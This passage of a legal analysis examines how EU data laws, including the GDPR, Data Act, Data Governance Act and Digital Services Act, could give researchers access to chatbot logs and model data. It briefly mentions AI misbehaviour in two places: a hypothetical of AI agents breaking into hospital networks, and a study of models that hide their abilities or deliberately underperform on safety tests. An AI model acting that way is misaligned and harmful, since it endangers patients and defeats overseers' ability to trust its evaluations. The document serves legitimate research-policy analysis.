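Consent is a further difficulty, since the GDPR requires it to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the use of health information needs explicit consent or another exception. Ruohonen and Mickelsson doubt that people understand what they agree to online, where they face either 20,000-word documents or vague banners. They also expect consent for data altruism to have difficulty meeting the requirement to be specific, because the data economy depends on uses that nobody foresaw when collecting the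 data.

A single study with a clear question can easily state a specific purpose, but the wording may affect who takes part. If Project A's form says that the team studies delusions, people convinced that their beliefs are true may refuse. The team could instead say that it studies how chatbots influence users' beliefs and mental health, which is honest and less likely to put them off. Whatever the wording, a person may be unable to give informed consent during a psychotic episode. The team could approach people after they have recovered, but it would then miss those who have not.

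Rewarding donors would also take the study outside the data altruism scheme. Donors may receive compensation only for the costs of making their data available, according to recital 45 in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*. If a university pays each participant 20 euros for a donation that takes a few clicks, the payment is probably a reward. The study could still be lawful under the GDPR.

It is unclear how willing people would be to donate their data. Surveys cited by Ruohonen and Mickelsson found that Europeans generally view the reuse of their health data positively but worry about commercialisation, security and misuse. Ruohonen and Mickelsson presume that people feel similarly about sharing other data for non-profit purposes. This may be too optimistic for chat histories, which can contain thoughts a person has told nobody else.

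### The other people in a chat

A user who tells a chatbot that their neighbour is sending them coded messages will probably mention the neighbour's name, and perhaps their address and habits. Under Article 2(16) of the Data Governance Act, a donor's consent covers only personal data "pertaining to them", so the user cannot consent to donating the neighbour's data. The university needs a separate legal ground for that data, and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR if the chat reveals, say, the neighbour's health or religion. Articles 15 and 20 of the GDPR also protect other people's rights, which might give a developer a reason to withhold parts of a chat.

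The safest approach is to replace names before the chat leaves the donor's device. A program could give each person a stable label, such as "Person 3", so that researchers can still see whether the donor grows more suspicious of that person. This would not always hide who they are, because a description such as "my sister, who runs the only pharmacy in the village" can identify someone without a name. The program could also classify the conversations on the device and send only the results. This would protect the people mentioned much better, but researchers could no longer read the conversations to check the program's classifications.

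### How many donated chats are enough?

Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in one conversation in 100,000. If conversations are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the behaviour occurs in one in 100,000 conversations (*p* = 0.00001), the team needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it collects only 10,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing. The team could then conclude only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/10,000, or 0.03 per cent, which is 30 times the true rate.

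If each donor gives 200 conversations, 300,000 conversations require 1,500 donors. But conversations from the same person are not independent, and a delusion is likely to appear in many conversations by a few users. If one user in 5,000 is affected, and the behaviour occurs in 10 of that user's 200 conversations, the overall rate is still one in 100,000 conversations. But the chance that 1,500 donors include at least one affected user is only about 26 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take about 15,000 donors and three million conversations.

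A large sample also does not help if affected people are less willing to donate. Suppose that 2 per cent of a chatbot's users are affected and that they donate at half the rate of everyone else:

| Group | Users | Share who donate | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Not affected | 98,000 | 10% | 9,800 |
| Total | 100,000 | 9.9% | 9,900 |

Of the 9,900 donors, 100 are affected, or about 1 per cent. The team would report half the true rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per cent. The sample could also overstate the rate. If people who felt harmed were eager to expose the company and 20 per cent of them donated, about 4 per cent of donors would be affected.

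These donation rates are assumptions, and a real team would not know them. If it knew that affected users were half as likely to donate, it could correct the estimate exactly. Weighting the sample by age or hours of use would help only if those characteristics explained the difference. If suspicion of strangers stops people from donating, a suspicious user will still be less likely to donate than a trusting user of the same age and habits. Withdrawals could make this worse, because users who grow more suspicious during the study may also come to distrust the researchers and withdraw their data.

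A developer could help by publishing the share of all users whose chats its safety filter flagged, and the same share among donors who agreed to the comparison. A large gap would suggest that the team's sample is skewed. The developer would not have to transfer non-donors' conversations, but it would have to cooperate, and its filter may miss many delusional chats.

User donation can therefore meet some of Project A's needs. It cannot reliably show how common the harm is among all users. It is better suited to measuring how the chatbot responds once a user has voiced a delusion, because the team then compares conversations within the affected group. Even so, the most severely affected users may still be missing. Donation is best suited to following individuals over time, because one export can contain months of a person's chats in order. A few hundred such histories could show whether the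 chatbot's agreement tends to come before or after a belief hardens.

### A proposal from Ireland

Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act*, suggest a different use for data altruism. The paper, from an Irish research centre, advises on how Ireland should apply the AI Act. Lewis and colleagues argue that methods for assessing AI's risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination, are still immature. Companies and public bodies must nevertheless manage these risks in systems that the Act classes as high-risk, for example in recruitment or social security.

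They recommend that Ireland consider setting up altruistic data-sharing bodies through which regulators, public services and their private suppliers would exchange measurement methods and benchmarking data. Groups especially exposed to the risks, such as patients, employees and benefit recipients, would also take part, along with organisations that represent them, including trade unions and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. They also want national authorities to look for good practice in using the Data Governance Act to share data from regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under supervision, and from tests in real-world conditions.

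The proposal does not cover frontier model data, but a similar scheme could help Project A. Recovered patients could donate chats in which a bot had reinforced their delusions, and psychiatrists could label those chats. Every developer could then be asked to run the same test on its own model and publish the score. This would let researchers compare models without moving millions of conversations.

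Lewis and colleagues do not explain why suppliers would contribute data that might expose faults in their products. A developer that has the test conversations from a shared benchmark can also train its model to pass them, so the altruism body would need to keep some of the conversations secret and run those tests itself.

### What the Digital Omnibus would remove

The Omnibus would shorten the rules on data altruism. A recital in the June draft, the Council of the European Union's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), calls the rulebook, the consent form and the duty to have national altruism policies unnecessary. It refers to guidance on personal data in scientific research being prepared by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. A single EU register would replace the national ones.

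Dropping the national policies would change little. Article 16 provides only that member states "may" adopt them, although the European Commission and the Council both describe them as an obligation. Governments that adopt them must notify the Commission. Member states could still adopt such policies after the Omnibus, as the Commission acknowledges.

Similarly, organisations have never had to follow the rulebook. The Commission expects that removing the rulebook will save them compliance costs and make data sharing more attractive. It concedes that its changes to the Data Governance Act's sharing rules could reduce oversight, transparency and users' trust, but expects the effects to be limited while the market is so small. EDRi opposes any weakening of the duties on data altruism organisations and warns against a parallel regime that would be easier to misuse than the GDPR.

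Removing the consent form is harder to justify. Respondents to the Commission's consultation named legal complexity as the main obstacle, and a standard form is one of the few measures that would reduce it. Without one, each research team must draft its own text and persuade donors, ethics committees and perhaps several national authorities that it is valid. The Board's guidance may explain what valid consent requires, but each team would still have to turn those requirements into a form.

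A change elsewhere in the Omnibus could affect chat donation more than any of these. The Commission's proposal would let companies refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their own data. A developer might argue that requesting a chat history to give it to a university is such an abuse. If a regulator or court agreed, donors would have to rely on the narrower portability right or on any export function the developer chose to offer.

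## Can the Data Act or the rules on public-sector data force developers to share?

Data intermediaries and data altruism depend on voluntary sharing, but the European Union's *Data Act* (2023) makes some sharing compulsory. Its Chapter II gives users of connected products, such as cars and smart speakers, a right to the data those products generate, and its Chapter V lets public bodies demand company data in cases of exceptional need. Chapter II of the Data Governance Act covers the re-use of confidential data that public bodies already hold. Each set of rules applies to some frontier model data, but to very little of what the two test projects need.

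### Is a chatbot a connected product?

The Data Act defines a connected product as an item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can communicate that data. A chatbot on a website is not an item. However, the right also covers "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions, or that somebody later connects to it to add to or adapt its functions. Under recital 17, such a service must exchange data with the product and be able to affect how it behaves, for instance by sending it commands. A chatbot app that only answers questions does neither in any relevant sense, even though it might seem to add a function to the phone it runs on.

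The Data Act defines a virtual assistant as software that processes spoken or written requests and, in response, gives access to other services or controls connected products. A chatbot linked to a smart home could meet this definition. But Article 1(4) covers assistants only "insofar as they interact with a connected product or related service", and recital 23 excludes any other data they produce.

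If a user tells a smart speaker to turn off the bedroom lamp, the Data Act covers the data from that command. If the user then asks whether the neighbour is using the lamp to send coded messages, the assistant can answer without contacting the lamp, so the Act doesn't cover that exchange. Project A, the study of chatbots and delusions, needs exchanges of the second kind.

The strongest case for sharing under the Data Act is a product that cannot work without the chatbot, such as a talking toy whose replies come from a developer's model. The chat service is then a related service, and the child's questions are user actions that it records. The manufacturer still has two arguments for withholding the conversations. Article 1(2) excludes "content", and recital 16 gives examples such as text and audio, which are often covered by intellectual property rights. Recital 15 also excludes information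 that proprietary, complex algorithms derive from the raw data. This exclusion certainly covers a safety filter's risk score and may cover the chatbot's replies. If it covers the replies, parents would receive only the child's half of the conversation. Article 7 also normally exempts toys made by small independent companies from the sharing obligations.

The right does not cover the other kinds of frontier model data. Training data and weights exist before anyone uses the product, so its use does not generate them. Activations arise during use, but the Act covers only "readily available data" and does not oblige companies to store data that their product is designed to discard. Chapter II therefore does not help Project B, which tests whether a model conceals what it knows.

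### Who could pass device data to a researcher?

Users decide whether to obtain the data themselves or have the company send it to a third party, and recital 33 lists research organisations among the possible recipients. Someone else can make the request for a user, so a university could collect permissions from a thousand households and file the requests itself. The company must supply data of the same quality as its own, in real time where relevant and feasible. It can generally charge a non-profit research organisation only the cost of making the data available. The right is broader than data portability under the GDPR because it includes non-personal data and does not depend on the legal ground for processing.

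This would suit a team studying whether home assistants take actions nobody requested, such as unlocking a door, because records of commands and device responses are central to what the Act covers. It would suit Project A less well, even if the conversations fell within the Act. Article 6 forbids third parties from using the data for profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics) unless this is necessary for a service the user requested. Software that tracks whether someone's beliefs are hardening looks very much like profiling, so the university would have to argue that taking part in a study is a service. Households could perhaps avoid the problem by downloading the data and handing it over themselves, because Article 6 is aimed at data the company sends at the user's request.

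The Act also limits voluntary sharing. Under Article 4(14), companies may give non-personal product data to third parties only to fulfil their contract with the user. A speaker manufacturer that wanted to share such data with a university would therefore need its users' agreement, for example through a contract term. The National Law Review lists this restriction among the burdens that the Digital Omnibus would leave in place.

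Business customers may also be able to use Chapter VI of the Data Act, which helps customers of cloud services switch providers and take their input and output data with them, except for the provider's trade secrets and intellectual property. A clinic that rented a chatbot for its patients could then export the conversations and, if the GDPR allowed it, share them with researchers. But it is unclear whether a rented chatbot counts as a cloud service under the Act. The National Law Review notes that the definition is contested for many software services, and the Omnibus would not settle it.

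### Trade secrets and the Omnibus

A company cannot refuse a Chapter II request merely because the data contains trade secrets. It must first identify them and try to agree with the recipient on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement. It may withhold the secrets if the two sides do not agree or if the recipient breaks the agreement. It may refuse outright only in exceptional circumstances, if it demonstrates that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage despite the safeguards. The recipient can challenge a refusal before the national authority or a court.

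The Omnibus would make refusal easier. According to the National Law Review, the Council's text drops the condition of exceptional circumstances and lowers "highly likely" to "likely". It also lets companies refuse if there is a high risk that the secrets will reach entities under the jurisdiction of countries with weaker legal protection, including EU organisations that such entities control. A European institute controlled by a foreign foundation could face this objection even if it kept all the data in Europe.

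In its June draft, the Council of the European Union justifies the new ground for refusal by citing the irreparable harm that leaks can cause and the difficulty of enforcing secrecy abroad. Under the draft's recitals, companies should assess each case and not reject everyone from a particular country. EDRi accepts the aim but expects companies to use "foreign risk" as a default excuse, especially against small organisations that cannot afford to contest it. It wants companies to offer a secure form of access before they may refuse, and an independent authority to review refusals quickly. This seems a reasonable compromise, because secure access would remove much of the risk the Council describes. The change affects only device data, so it would matter far more to repair shops than to researchers who study frontier models.

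### What can public bodies demand?

Chapter V has a much wider scope, since it applies to any data that a private company holds. National public bodies, the Commission, the European Central Bank and other EU bodies can use it, but only when they show an exceptional need for the data to carry out their legal duties. The rules differ for personal and non-personal data:

| Data | Public emergency | Other exceptional need |
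|---|---|---|
| Non-personal, such as a safety filter's error rates | Available free of charge if the body cannot obtain it in time by other means | Available only for a specific public task set out in law, after the body has exhausted all other means; the developer can normally charge its costs and a reasonable margin |
| Personal, such as conversation logs | Available in pseudonymised form, and only if non-personal data is insufficient | Not available |

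A public emergency must be temporary, carry a risk of serious and lasting harm, and have been officially declared or determined under EU or national procedures. The definition includes major cybersecurity incidents.

Suppose AI agents running on one developer's model break into hospital networks in two member states and disable the hospitals' admissions systems. Both governments declare a major cybersecurity incident. A national cybersecurity agency needs to know how the agents got in and whether they will try again, so it asks the developer for records of the commands the agents sent and the safety filters they triggered.

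The agency must make a specific, written request and name the legal provision that gives it the task for which it needs the data. If the developer is established in another member state, an authority there examines the request first. The developer then has five working days to decline or seek changes. It may do either if it does not control the data, if another body has already requested similar data for the same purpose, or if the request fails the legal conditions. Unlike under Chapter II, it cannot refuse because disclosure would cause it serious economic damage. It must reveal trade secrets where strictly necessary, once the agency has taken measures to protect them.

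The command records may show what the agents did but not whether a person told them to do it. To find out, the agency might need the conversations in which users instructed the agents. It could request these in pseudonymised form if it showed that the command records were insufficient.

The agency could not make the developer rerun the model and record its activations, because a request must concern data that the developer already controls. The developer controls the weights, but the agency would have to show that it strictly needed them and would be responsible for keeping them secure. The agency also could not use Chapter V to investigate a crime, since Article 16 leaves that to other laws.

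### From the public body to the researcher

Article 21 allows the agency to share what it receives with researchers whose work is compatible with the purpose of the request. Under Recital 76, the sharing should be necessary for research or analysis that the agency cannot do itself. The researchers must work on a non-profit basis or have a public-interest mission recognised in law. Organisations do not qualify if a company has enough influence over them to gain preferential access to the results.

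A university team investigating why the model attacked the hospitals would probably qualify. Project A would not qualify, because delusions have nothing to do with the attack. Project B might, if the agency needed to know whether the model had concealed its abilities in earlier safety tests. The team would have only existing records, though.

The agency must tell the developer who will receive the data, why and for how long, and the developer can complain to the national authority. Researchers may keep the data for up to six months after the agency deletes its copy. Six months may be too short for peer review, and other teams could find it hard to check the results later.

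Researchers cannot start this process themselves, because the agency has to request the data and then choose to share it. A public university might be able to make its own request, since research organisations can be public sector bodies (recital 63), but it would have to show an exceptional need connected to its legal duties. A general mandate to conduct research is unlikely to be enough.

Outside emergencies, the conditions are very hard to meet. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how often chatbots reinforce delusions. It cannot request conversations, but it could ask how many the developer's filter flagged each month. The law would have to give it a specific task that it could not perform without these figures. It would also have to try other means first, including buying the data, relying on existing disclosure duties and seeking new legislation. Even then, recital 63 describes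 exceptional needs as unforeseeable and limited in time, whereas the ministry's question is ongoing.

### Should only emergencies count?

The Omnibus would abolish public bodies' requests for data outside public emergencies. Under the June draft, public bodies could still demand data to respond to an emergency or support recovery from it, though for recovery they could demand only non-personal data. Article 21 would remain, so researchers could still receive data that a public body obtained this way.

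Supporters argue that the narrower rule is clearer and cheaper for companies. Stefaan Verhulst, in Data Stewards' *Is this the end of Business-to-Government (B2G) sharing?*, cites a Commission estimate of 20 million euros in savings. But he criticises the change, arguing that long-term problems require regular access to data, which an emergency power cannot provide. An expert group on which he served had recommended permanent national structures for sharing companies' data with governments. He also wants companies to appoint "data stewards" to arrange voluntary sharing.

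EDRi objects that public authorities would lose access to data in areas such as AI-driven health systems and market surveillance, and would depend on whatever large companies chose to give or sell them. It also fears that governments could interpret "public emergency" too broadly. It proposes separate routes for emergencies and for other needs, with precise legal thresholds and independent oversight for the second.

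An emergency must be officially declared, which partly addresses the fear of broad interpretation, although member states have their own procedures for declaring one. EDRi's objection to losing access is sound in principle but matters less in practice, because the existing non-emergency route is so narrow that the health ministry would probably fail to get the data anyway. But without that route, Chapter V would not cover harms that build up slowly across millions of conversations, since governments are unlikely to declare an emergency over them. EDRi's second route would help with such harms if its thresholds were easier to meet than the present ones.

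### Re-using what public bodies already hold

Public bodies may also hold test results that developers gave them for other reasons. Chapter II of the Data Governance Act sets conditions for re-using data that a public body cannot publish openly because it contains, for example, trade secrets or personal information. The public body may require researchers to work in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which they cannot take copies. However, the Act creates no duty to allow re-use and does not release public bodies from their confidentiality obligations (Article 1(2)).

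The chapter also covers only public bodies of the member states, so it does not apply to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The AI Office is the body most likely to hold the relevant documents, because developers of the most capable models deal mainly with it. A researcher could request them from the Commission under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's law on public access to its institutions' documents. But the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, and the AI Act has its own confidentiality rules.

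A national authority might hold test results for a recruitment system built on a frontier model. If a university asked to re-use them, the authority would first have to decide whether to allow it. It could remove the trade secrets, but this might also remove details the researchers needed. If the trade secrets stayed in, the researchers would need the developer's permission, which the authority should help them seek where feasible.

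Article 17(3) of the Data Act forbids public bodies from offering data obtained under Chapter V for general re-use. A research team that the agency had not chosen under Article 21 therefore could not apply under the Data Governance Act for data from the hospital emergency.

The Omnibus would combine these re-use rules with the EU's open-data rules. Under the Council of the European Union's version, public bodies would still not have to allow re-use of protected data, and member states would decide for which purposes re-use is allowed. EDRi is more cautious about re-use than about public bodies' access to company data. It wants the law to state that re-use rules never create a duty to disclose personal data, and warns that combining the two sets of rules could make it unclear which safeguards apply.

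The draft would also still require member states to run single information points that list the data available from public bodies. If an authority listed its AI test results there, researchers would at least know that the results existed and whom to ask for permission.

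## What can vetted researchers obtain under the Digital Services Act?

Under the Data Act, researchers can obtain company data only with the help of a device's user or a public body. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give data directly to researchers. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, so OpenAI will soon have this duty too. Lawyers and politicians disagree about how much of ChatGPT it covers.

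### Two routes to data

Article 40 gives researchers one route to data that anyone can see on a service's website or app, such as public posts, and another to data that the company keeps private. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), a guide from the Commission's research service, sets out the conditions for each.

| | Public data (paragraph 12) | Non-public data (paragraphs 4 to 11) |
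|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Researchers, including those at non-profit bodies | Researchers who belong to a research organisation |
| Who decides | The company, which must give access without undue delay | The Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base |
| Conditions | Independence from commercial interests; disclosure of funding; ability to protect the data; a request limited to what the research needs | The same, plus a promise to publish the results free of charge |
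| Permitted purpose | To detect, identify and understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, or to assess the company's measures against those risks |

Universities and non-profit research institutes count as research organisations. Civil society groups that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission can also count, according to recital 97 of the Act. A testing organisation that sells evaluations to AI developers might struggle to show that it is independent of commercial interests.

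Both routes cover only research on systemic risk in the Digital Services Act's sense. Article 34(1) lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, freedom of information, children's rights and consumer protection;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

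The public route offers little to someone who studies ChatGPT because its answers, unlike posts on a social network, normally appear only to the user who asked. Conversations that users have published through a link might qualify. A team could also argue that an answer anyone can get by asking is publicly accessible, and that OpenAI must therefore tolerate large-scale automated questioning. Even if that argument succeeded, the team would still lack real users' conversations.

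### How a vetted researcher applies

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025), now numbered 2025/2050, sets the procedure for accessing non-public data. It entered into force on 29 October 2025. Each designated company must publish a catalogue describing the data researchers can request and suggesting ways to access it. The catalogue need not be complete, but researchers may also request data it omits, so a company cannot block a study by leaving a dataset out.

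The lead researcher applies through an online portal run by the Commission. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, which makes an initial assessment and forwards it, or directly to the coordinator in the company's country. The company's coordinator decides in both cases. For ChatGPT, that coordinator is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which also handles requests to Google, Meta, TikTok and X.

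The application must include:

- proof that each researcher belongs to a research organisation, a declaration of independence from relevant commercial interests, and a commitment to free publication;
- details of the project's funding;
- a description of the data, including its format and scope, and the reasons why the research needs it;
- the planned research activities and their timetable;
- the risks to confidentiality, security and personal data, and the measures that will reduce them;
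- a summary that the coordinator can publish.

If the team wants personal data, it must also name its legal basis under the GDPR. According to recital 30, the company already has one, because Article 40(4) creates a legal obligation to share the data and the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a ground for processing. The recital adds that the regulation satisfies one of the exceptions for sensitive data. A developer therefore has much less reason to cite the GDPR as an obstacle than under the voluntary schemes.

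The coordinator has 80 working days, or about 16 weeks, to send the company a "reasoned request" or tell the researchers why it will not. It can take longer if it gives a reason, such as that the data would leave the EU. It may consult data protection authorities and independent experts.

A reasoned request specifies when access starts and ends and what form it takes. The company may have to transmit the data to the researchers, or let them analyse it in a secure processing environment without taking copies. The coordinator chooses the form of access after considering the company's interests and suggestions. The company must supply documentation that makes the data understandable, such as codebooks and change logs. It can't add rules that hinder the research, such as a ban on standard analytical software. The coordinator publishes an overview of each request, which helps later teams see what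 kind of application succeeds.

### If the company objects

Under Article 40(5), the company has 15 days to ask the coordinator to amend the request. It can do so only on the grounds that it does not have access to the data or that sharing the data would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to give access, or other data that would serve the request's purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

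When a company claims not to have the data, the coordinator checks whether it has substantiated the claim and whether the problem is permanent. Under Recital 21, valid reasons include that the data does not exist or that technical restrictions such as encryption prevent access. When a company claims that access would create a vulnerability, the coordinator weighs how likely and severe the harm would be, and how far the planned form of access already reduces it. Commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter security. For example, if OpenAI objected that its logs would reveal how its safety filters work, the coordinator could move the study to a secure environment instead of cancelling it.

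A company that disagrees with the decision can ask for mediation and must pay for it. The coordinator does not have to take part. If the two sides fail to agree, the coordinator's decision stands. The company can go to court at any stage.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Coordinator decides on the application | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Company asks for an amendment | 15 days |
| Coordinator decides on the amendment | 15 days |
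| Company asks for mediation | 5 working days |
| Both sides choose a mediator and start | 20 working days |
| Mediation | 40 working days |

These limits add up to nearly eight months, not counting extensions or court proceedings. An AI developer may replace its main model in that time. A team should therefore ask for logs that show which version of the model gave each answer, so that it can identify the model its findings describe.

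### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The European Commission's official notice, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, briefly explains that ChatGPT is a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine because it responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web". PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the notice's reference number as IP/26/1772 and reports that the category previously contained only Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users in the EU, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million.

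The Commission could instead have called ChatGPT a very large online platform, the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this would have implied that a model's output is third-party material. Platform law generally protects companies from liability for such material. The label does not itself affect data access, since Article 40 applies to both categories.

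Neither label fits a chatbot perfectly. According to *Between Search and Platform* (2026), the Act does not place search engines in any of its three categories of intermediary services, and services like ChatGPT blur the boundary between search engines and platforms further. In *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), a statement from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, the lawyer Tobias Mast considers the classification reasonable. However, he points out that lawmakers designed the Act for services that distribute other people's content, whereas chatbots also create their own.

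Sources give different dates for when OpenAI's new duties begin. Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* gives the end of November 2026, and PPC Land gives the end of December. The Commission's notice and National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* give January 2027.

January is the best-supported date. A designated company has four months to comply from the day the Commission notifies it, which rules out November for a decision made on 31 August. The notice with the January date also appears to be a corrected version, because it lists Reddit under the Dutch regulator, as does the Commission's own list of designated services. PPC Land noticed that a press release had contradicted that list by placing Reddit under the Irish regulator. The exact day depends on when OpenAI received its notification.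 A team that applies in the first week of January can expect a decision around the end of April 2027, if the coordinator needs no extension.

### Does the designation cover the chat?

The user numbers that led to the designation cover only ChatGPT's online search features, so people who only chat with the model are not counted. OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* defines the count as average monthly users of "ChatGPT search". OpenAI declared 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026 and 185.6 million for the six months to September.

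A cross-party group of members of the European Parliament anticipated this problem and asked the Commission whether it would treat search and conversation as one service or two, and whether a split would leave gaps in regulation, MLex reported. The notice does not address either question. Mast pointed out in early September that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself.

On the narrow reading, the duties apply only when ChatGPT searches. Stan relays an example from the news site Politico in which the Act should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election, but perhaps not a conversation about whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish member of the European Parliament who worked on the Act, also told Politico that the strictest duties do not cover some of the chatbot's risks, according to Centrum.cz's *ChatGPT je podle EU vyhledávač*. The Commission has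 designated only part of a product before. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging service. In January 2026, the Commission designated WhatsApp based on the user numbers for Channels, the app's broadcasting feature.

The wide reading relies on Article 34(1), which requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a related system. In its notice, the Commission similarly claims powers to investigate the designated services and, "where applicable, any related system". But the words "where applicable" leave open whether ChatGPT has a related system.

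The underlying model is easier to classify as a related system than the chat function is. When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, the model reads the results and writes the reply, so it is hard to call the model unrelated to the search service. Vermeulen and Lemoine similarly argue that the design of a general-purpose model, including its training data, directly affects the information users receive. They therefore expect Article 34 to allow scrutiny of the model even if the chat function falls outside it.

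The chat function is harder to classify, because a person can talk to ChatGPT for hours without triggering a search. The comparison with Snapchat is imperfect, though, because Snapchat's users write their own private messages, whereas the same model writes ChatGPT's replies with and without search, often in one conversation. A rule that treated those replies differently would require the coordinator to divide conversations reply by reply. The wide reading is therefore more workable, but until the Commission or a court adopts it, OpenAI has a respectable argument for withholding ordinary chats.

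### What could Project A obtain?

Project A, the study of how often a chatbot reinforces delusions, fits the permitted purposes well. Its team could cite serious negative consequences for mental well-being, effects on public health and, if the sample included teenagers, the protection of minors. The scale of the service helps to show that the risk is systemic. If one user in 5,000 were affected, as in the earlier illustration, that would be about 37,000 of ChatGPT's 185.6 million search users. The team could also assess the company's safeguards, for example by checking whether the chatbot still encourages a delusion after a safety filter has flagged the conversation.

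Recital 13 gives examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, data about moderation systems, and the results of tests on new features. Conversation logs are not on the list, but they resemble engagement histories, and the list contains only current examples. Researchers could therefore request a million randomly selected conversations from EU users, with a stable code for each user, the model version and any warnings from safety filters.

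The coordinator might ask why the team does not collect donated chats instead, since researchers must justify a request for data that is available elsewhere. Under the recital, they can cite the poor quality or unreliability of the alternative data, so the team could point out that donors may not be typical users.

The dispute over scope matters more. If OpenAI only had to provide conversations that involved a search, the sample could be badly skewed. Suppose 200,000 of the million conversations involve a search, but only five of the 100 harmful ones do, because people describing a private belief rarely need the web. The team would then estimate a rate of one in 40,000, when the true rate is one in 10,000. With only five cases, the relative standard error would be about 45 per cent. The team would also lose most of the history it needs to see whether a user's beliefs harden.

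A smaller project would avoid this problem. The team could study what happens when users ask ChatGPT to find evidence online for a delusion, such as the belief that a neighbour's electricity meter can transmit coded messages. These conversations fall within the narrow reading because they involve a search. The team could learn from them whether ChatGPT selects sources that confirm the belief, but not how common the harm is overall.

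### What could Project B obtain?

Project B, which tests whether a model conceals what it knows, would struggle to meet the first condition. Deliberately poor performance on a safety test mostly concerns systemic risk as the AI Act defines it, which comes from a model's capabilities. To use Article 40, the team would have to connect its work to the search service. It could study whether ChatGPT withholds information it has when people ask about election candidates or medicines, and cite risks to civic discourse, public health or consumer protection. It could also cite public security if the model hides dangerous abilities, though the link to search would be weaker.

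The larger obstacle is that the team needs OpenAI to run the model on new prompts and record the activations. OpenAI could reply that the data does not exist, which is an accepted reason under recital 21. The team might answer that an interface to the running model is a form of access, since recital 17 allows for "other access modalities" that the company sets up. This argument is weak because the form of access determines how researchers receive data, and nothing in the regulation obliges the company to create new data.

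The weights do exist, but OpenAI would have a strong case that copies would endanger its security and trade secrets. The coordinator would also doubt that a study of election answers needed the weights.

The team could still obtain useful records under Article 40. If OpenAI has tested whether its models hide their abilities, the team could request the results and notes on changes to the model between tests. It might also obtain activations if the company saved them. These records would let the team examine how OpenAI reached its conclusions, but the team could not carry out the final step of its own study, altering the activations.

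### AI inside other designated services

Article 40 can also reach AI systems other than ChatGPT. In October 2025, before the designation, the Commission explained that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company integrated them into an already designated service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. One example is Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) also mentions ChatGPT's integration into Bing and the chatbot Grok on the social network X.

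Grok replies to users in public threads on X. Those replies are public data, so researchers can request them under paragraph 12 without being vetted. A team could use them to study whether Grok reinforces delusions, although people may confide less in public than in a private chat. The Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems in January 2026, which suggests that it considers at least this use of Grok to be within the Act.

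Researchers cannot use this route to study many other AI services. The list of very large search engines contains only Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT, so it does not include Anthropic's Claude or Google's separate Gemini app. Models still in testing are also excluded because they have no public users. Designation depends on audience size, so a developer with a very dangerous model and two million European users would have no duty to give researchers data under Article 40.

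### Requests, fines and court cases so far

The closest precedent for research on a chatbot comes from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies the social effects of automated systems. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that it is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews draw readers away from news sites and so harm media pluralism, which is among the fundamental rights in Article 34(1). They do not describe the data Google has supplied. The case is encouraging because it concerns AI-generated text, although AI Overviews are undisputedly part of Google's search engine.

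Figures on applications are scarce and not very encouraging. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that the researchers withdrew six of them, but it does not give the reasons. The procedure was only two months old at the time. Pierri and colleagues expected the first decisions in late February 2026, so these early withdrawals are weak evidence of how coordinators judge a well-prepared application.

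Enforcement has focused on access to public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency lists preliminary findings against X in July 2024 and against TikTok and Meta in October 2025, all partly about researchers' access to public data. The online marketplace AliExpress avoided a preliminary finding on this point by making commitments that became binding in June 2025.

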